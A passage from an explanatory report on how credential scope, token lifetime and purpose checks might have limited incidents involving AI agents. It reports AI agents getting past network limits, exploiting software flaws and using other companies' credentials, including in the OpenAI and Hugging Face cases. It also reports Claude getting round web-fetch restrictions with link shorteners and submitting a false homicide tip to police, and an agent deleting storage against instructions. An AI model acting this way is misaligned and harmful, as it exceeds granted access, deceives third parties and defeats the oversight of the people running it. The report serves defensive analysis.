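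Decoy keys can also make searching for keys risky for an agent. OpenAI is adding deception-based tripwires to its research systems, which could include decoys like those in *Optional Traps*. An agent searching for leaked keys is the most likely to pick up a decoy. But the tripwire would have to trigger an automatic shutdown or alert someone who acts on it. OpenAI's staff investigated an alert about the agents on 27 June and advised that stopping the test wasn't necessary.

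OpenAI concludes that least privilege remains vital but that no single control is fully robust. The events support this. The agents got past network limits, exploited unknown flaws and used credentials from several companies, so limiting any one credential would not have been enough.

### Actions that may need no credential

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes a different problem. During tests and ordinary work inside the company, Claude took actions on real websites that nobody had intended. Anthropic groups them into four categories:

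- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form when it shouldn't have
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact and considers them much less severe than its earlier cybersecurity incidents. It withholds the organisations' names and some details, partly to avoid exposing flaws in their systems.

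The form submissions are the clearest example of harm that a credential can't limit. According to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a local police department a tip about a homicide. The model claimed to remember seeing someone who matched the description, and left the name and contact fields blank. Anyone can submit an anonymous tip form, so there is no credential to restrict by purpose or set to expire.

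The category of data behind a token or a fee is more closely related to credentials, but it could cover several things. Claude might have used someone else's token, or found a page where the website failed to check for one. A shorter token lifetime could help in the first case, but in the second the website needs to fix its check.

A company can still limit such actions by treating web access as a form of authority. Its page-fetching tool could let an agent read a site but not submit anything to it, and a person could approve each form the task requires. If the tool allows only certain addresses, it should check the final destination of any shortened link. These limits work like a credential's scope, except that the company enforces them because the website doesn't.

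Anthropic chose a stricter remedy and cut live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern (2026) in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. In credential terms, the company removed a standing privilege. That prevents a false police tip from an evaluation, but it also rules out tests that need the live web and doesn't cover agents doing ordinary work for the company.

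### What each limit might have changed

Every answer in the table is an inference. "Checked purpose" means software outside the agent compares each action with the task and blocks any action that doesn't fit.

| Case | Narrower scope | Shorter lifetime | Checked purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | Probably less data lost at each organisation | Large reduction, but only if the attacker couldn't renew the tokens | Probably would have stopped bulk exports |
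| PocketOS, if Crane's account of the token is right | Would have stopped this deletion | Would have helped only if the token expired before the agent found it | Would have stopped it if Railway had enforced the token's purpose |
| Hugging Face, exposed user tokens | Little change, since uploading was a normal permission | Probably would have closed this way in, though others may have existed | No change, since Hugging Face didn't know the agents' tasks |
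| Hugging Face, internal credentials and forged tokens | Some containment, as one refused agent shows | Little change while agents controlled a server or a signing key | Little change, since agents could act through trusted systems |
| Claude's form submissions | No change from credentials, though a read-only web tool would have stopped them | No change | Probably would have stopped them if every form needed approval |

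Drift and PocketOS are the two incidents where a purpose check would most likely have worked, by restricting which operations a credential allowed. Salesforce would have needed to limit exports in the Drift incident, and Railway would have needed to block a domain token from deleting storage in the PocketOS incident.

### Why these cases can't give a success rate

Limits that work rarely produce a public report. Suppose 100 thieves copy tokens, and 99 of the tokens expire before the thieves can use them. Only the remaining theft is likely to become news, and readers might conclude that short token lifetimes don't work. One agent's requests at Hugging Face were refused, but this is on record only because the wider attack succeeded and OpenAI investigated it.

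Crediting narrow scopes with every incident they could have prevented overstates their benefit, because other safeguards might have prevented the same incidents. At PocketOS, the agent ignored its instructions, the token was within its reach, the token permitted deletion, Railway asked for no confirmation, and the recent backups were in the same volume. Changing any one of these might have saved the data or made it easy to restore, so the incident could be counted in the statistics for five different remedies.

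The reports also come from people and companies with an interest in how readers judge them. Crane had contacted lawyers before publishing and blamed both Cursor and Railway. Salesloft hired Mandiant, the Google-owned security company whose staff had helped investigate the theft. OpenAI and Anthropic described their own models' behaviour. These interests could affect which failures the accounts emphasise, though they do not make the accounts false.

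Wijk and colleagues provide the most independent account and took no payment for it, but OpenAI set the period they examined and could remove non-public information. The agreed questions did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how far the security compromise extended, so most of the detail about credentials comes from OpenAI. The investigators also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, although agents running that model had taken part in the attack. They found errors in its analysis and expect others remain.

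The simplest gap to fill is that none of these accounts gives both the intended lifetime of the main stolen or misused credential and its age when the misuse began. Readers could use those two figures to work out how much sooner a shorter lifetime would have ended the access.
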